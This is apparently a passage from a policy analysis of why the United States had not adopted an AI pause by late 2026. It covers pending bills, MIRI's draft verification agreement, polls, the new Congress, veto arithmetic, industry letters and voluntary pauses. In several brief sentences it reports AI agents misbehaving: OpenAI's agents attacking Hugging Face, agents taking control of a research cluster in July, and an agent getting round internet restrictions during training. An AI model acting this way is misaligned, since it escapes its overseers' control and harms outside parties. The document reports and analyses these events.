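Earlier departments and agencies give a rough idea of how long a Department of AI might take to start operating. The Department of Education opened about six and a half months after President Carter signed the law that created it, and the Department of Homeland Security took in most of its agencies within about three months. Both mainly reorganised existing staff, but a Department of AI would have to recruit many of its specialists, often from the companies it regulated and at much lower pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a newer kind of agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Senate Republicans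 objected to its structure, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013.

The safety rules could take longer than the hiring. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to nearly fourteen. Congress could let the department issue emergency rules first and take comments later, which might shorten this to a few months. Without that authority, two to four years seems a reasonable guess for how long it would take to put a pause in place under a cooperative president and Senate.

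Presidents who dislike an agency often leave its posts empty, but a president who wanted AI development to resume would have a reason to fill the department's posts quickly. That president could appoint a small staff, publish minimal rules and declare the department ready. Senators who wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the secretary, and campaigners could sue over the rules, hoping to prolong it while a court considered the case.

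A fixed term would be clearer. Congress could, for example, set the pause at 18 months and require a vote to extend it. Supporters might lose that vote, but companies and courts would know when the obligation ended. The data-centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March has a weakness similar to the September bill's, because it would last until Congress passed further legislation.

### Two bills for stopping a particular system

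Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes its core as a federal version of the California and New York laws, including reports on the risks of models that developers use only internally.

The commerce secretary's power to suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" is a conditional halt. Unlike a compute threshold, it would apply to small but dangerous models as well as large ones, and it could stop training before release. But officials would have to anticipate the danger. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff did not trace the attack to their agents until about a week after it peaked. A government office relying on the company's reports would have found out even later, when it could have argued only that another attack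 was imminent.

In a first assessment, made before he had read the full bill, thezvi objected that enforcement would depend on a single under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary. If that person did not want to enforce the law, he argued, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state rules. A commerce secretary who opposed a halt could therefore block one by appointing an under secretary with the same view. Thezvi also thought the bill did not require catastrophic risk to be reduced below any particular level.

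The AI Kill Switch Act, which would have Homeland Security issue shutdown orders, is simpler. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, inspectors could check the shutdown mechanism fairly easily by watching a drill. The mechanism would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. It also depends on the developer keeping control of its computers, and OpenAI temporarily lost exclusive control of a research cluster to its agents in July.

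Neither bill would have stopped any work on the day it became law. Together they might still help supporters of a pause, because a later Congress could more easily extend a halt if an agency already knew where large training runs were and had practised shutting them down.

### MIRI's draft agreement and how inspectors would verify it

A national law binds only one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team, instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill, and monitor runs above 10^22. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23. The agreement would also restrict research that makes superintelligence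 easier to build, including research into more efficient training, so the limits should weaken more slowly than in the calculation above.

The two countries do not trust each other, so most of the agreement concerns verification. Governments would first have to find the chips. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them, and move existing chips into monitored facilities. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

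That limit makes sense given how fast a hidden cluster could break the rules. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need about a month. Inspectors therefore cannot concentrate only on giant data centres, because a cheat could do a forbidden run in ordinary-looking business premises.

Governments would then have to check what the monitored chips were doing. Electricity use and network traffic can show whether thousands of chips are working together on one training run or answering separate customer requests. Inspectors could also ask an operator to repeat a small part of its declared work and compare the results. Governments would want to do this without exposing trade or military secrets, and no two rival states have tried it at scale. Research is even harder to monitor, because an efficient new training method can fit in a short file.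 For research, the draft relies on legal prohibitions, inspections and whistleblowers.

Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. An early draft is still worthwhile on Kingdon's account, and it would be more useful if governments had tested the verification methods before a policy window opened.

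### How the proposals do on Kingdon's tests

The scores below are judgements based on the texts, the published reactions and the calculations above.

| Test | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Medium. Large training runs are fairly easy to find, but the end of the pause is ill-defined | Medium. Reports and audits are practical, but officials may notice danger too late | Medium to high for models on company servers, low for downloaded ones | Low at present, because nobody has tested verification between rivals |
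| Fit with specialists' values | Divided | Medium. It builds on state laws, but overriding those laws is contentious | Fairly high | Divided |
| Tolerable cost | Low for developers and investors | Medium to high | High | Low |
| Public acceptance | Uncertain once people learn what they would give up | Probably high | Probably high | Uncertain |
| Political receptivity | Low in late 2026 | Medium, with sponsors from both parties | Medium, with sponsors from both parties | Very low |

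A high score is always favorable here, so a high score on cost means that governments and companies could easily bear it. Specialists in this field are unusually divided. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the Sanders bill, which would halt the systems their employers were building. The report also says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

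The bills that would stop the least do best, much as one would expect from Kingdon's account. But the Sanders bill has bigger problems than technical feasibility. A rule against training runs above 10^25 operations would work for at least its first year, and Congress could fix the problems with safety repairs and the end date in committee. The text is not yet ready to pass, which supports a weaker version of the second common explanation for the lack of a pause: the available mechanism is unfinished, and hardly anybody with power over the timetable has had a reason to finish it.

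Hemesath (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond a lack of effort, because deep uncertainty makes it hard to develop a worked-out alternative. In policy analysis, deep uncertainty means that experts disagree about how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them, so nobody can calculate the best policy. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress could require new tankers to have double hulls because naval architects knew what a double hull was and roughly what it would do. Advanced AI has no agreed equivalent, and researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and whether existing tests can detect them.

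Uncertainty can justify starting a pause, since stopping does not require anyone to know the right safety method, but ending the pause requires someone to decide what would make it safe to continue. The Sanders bill leaves that decision to a department that does not exist. FRONTIER leaves a similar decision, about when a risk is imminent and catastrophic, to a Commerce official. Better drafting can make these decisions clearer, but it cannot provide the missing science needed to make them.

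### Objections to the design of a pause

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the discretion that legislation of this kind would give the executive. An official who could suspend any developer over an "imminent" risk might use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. The Pentagon's supply chain label for Anthropic and the June shutdown of the company's models make this worry easy to understand.

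A threshold written into law partly answers the objection, because it applies to every company and leaves less to an official's judgement than the powers the executive already uses. Congress could also require written findings and set an early expiry date. But a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, as the efficiency figures show, so someone has to be able to change it. The objection weakens the case for FRONTIER's emergency power more than the case for a general pause, and it is a good argument for limiting by statute how far the secretary can move the threshold each year.

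Others object that a pause would forgo the benefits of better AI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in the ITIF (2026) statement that better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Supporters can answer that people would keep the systems already on sale, and that the ban on superintelligence is separate from the temporary pause. But some benefits would still be lost or delayed. If a paused system would have helped to find a cancer drug, patients would wait longer for it, and the wait would grow with every month that the department remained understaffed.

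Some people who take the danger seriously share the objection about rivals abroad. In an outline for AI legislation published on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned.

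The Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its pause would begin before any other country had agreed to anything. How much this matters depends on the length of the American lead and on how well export controls limit China's supply of chips. A pause of a few months might barely reduce the lead, but a three-year pause could eliminate it, and developers elsewhere may be no more careful. Congress could reduce the risk by extending the pause only if rivals had also stopped. Supporters correctly add that a lead is worth less if nobody can control the resulting system, but this persuades only people who already think loss of control is likely. Amodei has a financial interest in a slower pace that lets his company continue, but he could still be right about China.

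A pause might also lead to a burst of progress when it ended. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Suppose that during a two-year pause, companies' chip capacity kept growing fourfold a year and efficiency improved threefold a year. The first training run after the pause could then use 16 times as much computation nine times as efficiently, a 144-fold increase in effective computation. Engineers and regulators would face that increase all at once, without having studied any intermediate models.

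The example is deliberately extreme, because investors would probably buy fewer chips during a pause, and researchers who could not train large models would find fewer improvements. Even in the extreme case, AI at the end of the two years would be no more advanced than if development had never stopped, so the world would have gained some time. Whether that time was worth the sudden jump would depend on how safety researchers used it, and they would have only older models to study. Congress could limit the jump by raising the threshold in steps, perhaps threefold every six months, and requiring tests after each step. The Sanders bill's charter system might allow a similar staged return if the department limited how much each new system could exceed the last.

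## Public opinion, Congress and the presidential veto

Congress could fix most of the drafting problems in the Sanders bill, but the bill would still need enough votes to pass. Public opinion turned against the AI industry during 2026, and on 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, stays in office until January 2029 and can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

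### Polls on a pause and polls on safety rules

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and large majorities wanted safety rules. Support for a pause was lower and varied widely with the question.

The polls in the table below vary in neutrality. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for AI regulation but published its full questions. Data for Progress, whose result appears in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, is a progressive polling firm. The London firm Public First ran a poll for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives that poll's sample and its split by 2024 vote. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describe the other two, which are ordinary news polls.

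| Pollster | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | The same temporary ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
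| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause or continue development of more advanced AI models | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few said stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October, US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |

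The temporary ban in the June survey, which is close to an AI pause, won easily against no regulation, with 63 per cent, but lost heavily against safety standards, with 21 per cent. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, which seems right. Members of Congress also had milder options, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, so the 21 per cent figure is probably the better guide to the choice they faced.

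In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This figure may overstate support for a halt, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions the drawbacks. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had control.

The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so someone who wanted only the ban had to accept or reject both. Politico's question avoids this problem. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 per cent chose a pause. Trump voters split 44 to 40 in favour, but a four-point gap would barely be distinguishable from chance even in the full sample of 2,064, and Trump voters were only part of that sample, so the poll shows only that they were divided.

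CBS News found that most people wanted AI to slow down and also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A politician can endorse both goals, but a government that halts its own companies may have to give up the second. Respondents were also hopeful about medical and scientific discoveries, which a pause would delay.

In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 73 per cent who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

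### How much AI affected the vote

Salience, meaning how much an issue sways votes, is harder to measure than opinion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Wiblin offers a more modest personal judgement in *The Congress that could decide AI*, where he says that AI was not among the top three issues but was "maybe the fourth or fifth" driver of the backlash against Republicans.

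The two claims are compatible, because a voter could name many major factors. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. A factor that mattered to 56 per cent could easily rank fourth or fifth. When voters had to pick the most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

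The exit poll question also combined AI and data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes its authors' August survey of 1,000 adults, which gives some idea of what people had in mind. Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

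In the same survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 per cent. Some of the link between opposing data centres and preferring Democrats remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But they measured voting intentions only once, so they could not tell whether data centres had changed anyone's vote. People who disliked Trump for other reasons may also have disliked the data centres he was promoting.

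Kingdon's "national mood" is the mood that politicians perceive, and their campaigns suggest they perceived anger about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, among the candidates who centred their campaigns on the issue. Far fewer candidates ran on halting AI itself. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data centres, but he campaigned mainly against local construction.

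### The new Congress

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, gave the count on 1 December as at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Democratic Senate total includes independents who sit with the party, such as Sanders. Other reports differ because they came out while more races were unsettled. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), for example, had 256 to 169 and 55 to 44.

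The winners do not take their seats until 3 January 2027. In early December, Republicans still controlled the timetable in both chambers. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by January lapses, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

The incoming leaders promised action on AI in general terms. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, had called on lawmakers to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Before Chuck Schumer won re-election as the Senate Democrats' leader on 1 December, his spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on serious risks that would also keep America "at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Neither statement committed them to a pause, and the aim of keeping America at the forefront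 fits poorly with one.

Democrats had not settled who would write the legislation either. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a special committee on AI, partly because he thought the party's earlier working group had left the impression that "we haven't done anything". Jeffries had not ruled out a similar committee in the House, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

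Committee chairs affect the prospects for a pause because they decide which bills get hearings. The Sanders bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is in line to chair. Her AI framework, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, would make developers report incidents such as loss of control and unsafe recursive self-improvement, which is much weaker than a halt. Sanders expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour instead.

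Supporters of a halt gained some ground. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill for a conditional halt, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain safeguards exist. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause should be at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1", The Standard reported. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but its stated aims include preserving American leadership in AI.

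### The votes a bill needs

In the Senate, ending a filibuster (extended debate that prevents a vote) takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The number of Republicans needed is the threshold minus the number of Democrats who vote yes. In the table, there are 56 Democratic senators and 259 Democratic representatives. In the last column, a quarter of the Democrats in each chamber, 14 senators and 65 representatives, vote no.

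| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if a quarter of Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 24 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 18 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 96 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25 |

If every Democrat voted to override a veto, the override would also need the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and somewhat under a fifth of House Republicans. If a quarter of Democrats defected, it would need more than half of the Republicans in each chamber. Democratic unity therefore matters much more than the few undecided House seats, which could change the House figures by only one or two votes. Democrats are much more likely to unite behind a bill requiring safety tests than behind one that shuts down training runs.

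A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster, but the president could still veto a bill. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill. Must-pass bills like that one offer a possible way round a veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that one strong enough to matter could not get the 67 needed to override a veto.

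### Trump's position and the Republicans who differ

Trump argues that new restrictions are unnecessary. Besides calling the danger a hoax, he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Roll Call reported. He prefers to let companies police themselves, most visibly through the White House accord that six of them signed that month. His administration also counts on AI for economic growth. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of respondents disapproved of his handling of AI.

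Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, a worry many Democrats also take seriously. This objection is stronger against a pause by the United States alone than against one that China also observes. Trump's own policy on chips makes his argument less convincing. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By the following May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite, though none had shipped. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. By late November, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding new chip restrictions to the defence bill. The China argument therefore influenced Congress more than the case for a pause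 did, and it mostly led to proposals to slow China's AI development, not America's.

Some Republicans want more regulation than Trump does. In September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a compulsory "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after. Josh Hawley has his testing bill, and Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran have each worked with a Democrat on the emergency powers described earlier. Ted Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk".

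Senators Kennedy, Hawley and Cruz might provide three of the four Republican votes needed to end a filibuster on a testing or shutdown bill. Their proposals are no reason to expect the same votes for a pause, because each proposal would let development continue until something went wrong.

### Democrats who do not back a pause

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders' call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that none endorsed a halt and about half did not reply, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom. Almost none criticised Sanders either. The former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel came closest, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before going on to talk about energy.

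Several of the others also preferred to discuss data centres. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading the House bill for a data-centre moratorium, but her office declined to comment on halting AI itself. Cory Booker and Chris Van Hollen pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay their own energy costs. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought some hopefuls might be waiting for the midterm results before taking a clearer position.

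Khanna, who had avoided the question in August, later co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill. In September, Van Hollen said "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Taken literally, this is a call for a pause, but he may have meant only that rules should come soon, since the measures he named were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

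### Election spending and lobbying

The AI industry started spending on the 2026 elections early. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wanted light national rules in place of stricter state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures are from early in the campaign, and final spending was probably higher.

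None of this money came from a donor that wanted a government-imposed pause. Anthropic made the largest of the safety-side contributions above, and its chief executive opposes a pause. A candidate worried about industry attacks could therefore find a wealthy ally more easily by supporting safety tests than by supporting a pause.

Companies also lobby officials directly. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects, not only AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Personal access to the president can matter more than these sums suggest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia has also looked for lobbyists with ties to Democrats.

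The AI industry had a bad election despite its campaign spending. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in the House, and voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures restricting data centres that Talking Points Memo counted. Campaign money may affect which AI bills legislators will sponsor more than it affects who wins, but that influence is hard to separate from legislators' sincere doubts about a pause.

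### Beijing, Brussels and London

Other governments also had political reasons not to impose a pause. China's leaders could order one without a public campaign or a contested vote, but they have promoted rapid adoption, and a government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The European Commission would normally have to propose a law and then win over both the European Parliament and most member states. It has been trying to attract AI companies, and in 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. Few leading developers are European, so a halt within the EU alone would stop little frontier training. Britain is the most useful comparison with Washington because a government with a large majority can usually pass the laws it wants, and no president can veto them. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of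 Commons in 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it did not propose a pause.

### Whether the veto is the real obstacle

Wiblin sees the presidential veto as the main barrier to strong AI legislation. On this view, the public is worried, both parties have members who want to act, and the companies themselves are asking for more time, so the window for a pause may be blocked by the president rather than missing.

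A president can veto only what Congress has passed, and in 2026 the Sanders bill never left committee in either chamber. The Republican leaders who could have moved it had their own objections, and Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium outright. In the multiple streams framework, the pause had not yet got through an agenda window, so it had not reached the decision window that a veto would close.

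The veto may have mattered even without a vote in Congress. Legislators have little reason to spend months on a bill they expect the president to veto, and some may support a pause privately but see no point in saying so.

However, Congress often debates bills that have no chance of becoming law. A party that controls one chamber uses them to show voters what it would do with the presidency, and minority members press for votes they expect to lose. Trump opposed AI restrictions, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Fear of a veto did not stop them from asking for safeguards, so it does not explain very well why so few asked for a pause.

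Trump's veto is an even weaker explanation for the possible presidential candidates' reluctance. Any of them who won in 2028 would hold the veto themselves, yet in August none would endorse a halt. They may have worried about losing moderate voters or about China, or thought a pause was a bad idea. Any of these reasons could explain why politicians were not treating a pause as a real option.

Trump's influence goes well beyond his veto. Republican leaders in Congress usually follow him, and if he had come out for a pause in September, Johnson would probably have found it much harder to refuse a hearing. Trump could also have ordered a short halt himself, though on shaky legal grounds. His opposition therefore helped keep the agenda window shut, and it explains more than his veto alone does. The explanation is still incomplete, because the senior Democrats who disagreed with him about the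 danger mostly wanted tests, audits and shutdown powers rather than a pause.

From January the veto could matter more directly. A kill-switch or testing bill might pass both chambers in 2027 and then fail because Trump vetoed it, a clear case of a blocked decision window. For a pause to fail the same way, Cantwell or another chair would first have to give it a hearing, and Schumer and Jeffries would have to start counting votes for it. By early December, none of them had said they would.

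## What governments adopted when attention to AI rose

Governments acted on AI in 2023, after ChatGPT made it a major political subject, and again in 2026, although party leaders in Congress showed little interest in an AI pause that year. Both times, officials mostly turned to measures that somebody had already worked out. They accepted voluntary promises from companies, set up testing bodies and moved to restrict chip sales, but they did not make any developer stop training a model.

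### The 2023 letter and the policies that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory stopped and no government ordered one to.

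In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At the end of October, President Biden signed the executive order that led to the reporting rule for large training runs. The Bletchley summit took place days later, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

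Besides a pause, the people who signed the letter wanted outside audits, watermarks, public money for safety research and tracking of large training runs. Governments took up several of these requests, which were easier than the pause to couple with the problem and political streams. Companies already tested their own models, so promising to do so required little change, and Biden could demand reports under the Defense Production Act without a new law from Congress. For the pause, the letter gave no method for predicting whether a new model would be more powerful than GPT-4 and did not specify who would check that the laboratories had stopped.

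The fear behind the letter still seems to have influenced governments. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which people described AI as a threat to humanity. The British government published plans for light regulation with no new AI regulator in March 2023, then hosted a summit on AI's most extreme risks that November.

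### Leicht's judgement on the first window

By the end of 2024, much of this looked fragile. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that "the policy window was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Leicht also thought Biden's order was in danger, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

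Leicht thought that advocates had tried to regulate technology that did not exist yet. The rules would create paperwork for companies immediately but benefit nobody until the danger arrived. Advocates also had to describe that danger vividly to get attention, which left some decision-makers with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. When the evidence turned out weaker, advocates lost credibility. Opponents of SB 1047 had also learned to work together, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

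He considered the safety institutes the best result of the period because they had built expertise while attracting little opposition. However, they attracted little opposition partly because they restricted hardly anyone. They were still exposed to politics, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute, dropping "safety" from its title.

Leicht suggested that advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible. He conceded that this advice is weaker if AI could become very dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Smaller accidents happened in 2026, but the first official responses were again mostly voluntary measures. Bad timing may have hurt the 2023 campaign, but it cannot fully explain why a pause failed to catch on.

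### Calls from inside the industry in 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The most prominent appeals of 2026 came from people building AI, who asked for less than a ban.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach of Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 people who signed at launch included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international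 coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported the request but also saw it as preparation for later coordination.

The signatories, more than a thousand insiders, wrote that the world "lacks" these tools, and so publicly agreed with a version of the claim that no workable mechanism is ready. Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may have reflected the regulatory climate. Officials had already forced OpenAI to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and divide it into restricted tiers, in addition to the June action against Anthropic. A government can also easily grant a request for tools without slowing anyone down, by funding research for years.

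Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that he wanted independent evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second would need an antitrust waiver so that competitors could agree on a rate of progress. The plan includes a full pause only as the last of four possible levels of agreement with China.

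Amodei had to ask for coordination because each company fears being the only one to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this fear in July. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players choose between racing and pausing. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and their confidence that there is a prize at all. For some values both pause, and for others both race. There are also cases where both prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, and cases where the leader pauses while the follower rushes to catch up.

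According to the column, Amodei assumes the last of these, because he wants to slow American development while restricting China's supply of chips. In the model, however, the follower stops rushing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. This is a fair criticism of the plan as a way to reach an agreement, although a chip shortage could still delay a follower that never wanted an agreement.

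The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company all endorsed the essay within two days. But Musk qualified his endorsement, adding that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, which would limit releases but not training. Trump dismissed the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

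### Voluntary pauses and the White House accord

Some companies did pause part of their training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round internet restrictions during a training run, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more broadly and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

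These pauses showed that a leading developer can interrupt training and still release products soon afterwards. But OpenAI's first pause began and ended in August, when Congress is normally in recess. Voluntary pauses also gave opponents of a law an example to cite. Two companies had already slowed down by themselves when Speaker Johnson said in September that companies could do so.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

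This coupling was quick and fairly simple. Seventeen days earlier, Amodei had offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. Trump wanted a response to public alarm that did not involve new restrictions. The companies could sign without giving up much more than some had already offered, and the president could say he had acted. Five of the six companies had also joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, with Nvidia joining in a second round that September.

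It would be a mistake to treat every AI measure of 2026 as a reaction to the July incidents, because several were older.

| Measure | Date | Could the July incidents have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Became law in September 2025 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Became law in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and the Commerce letter to Anthropic | June 2026 | No |
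| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in June 2026 | No, although its sponsors revised it later |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July 2026 | Partly, but its organisers may have started earlier |
| Voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September 2026 | Yes, at least in part |
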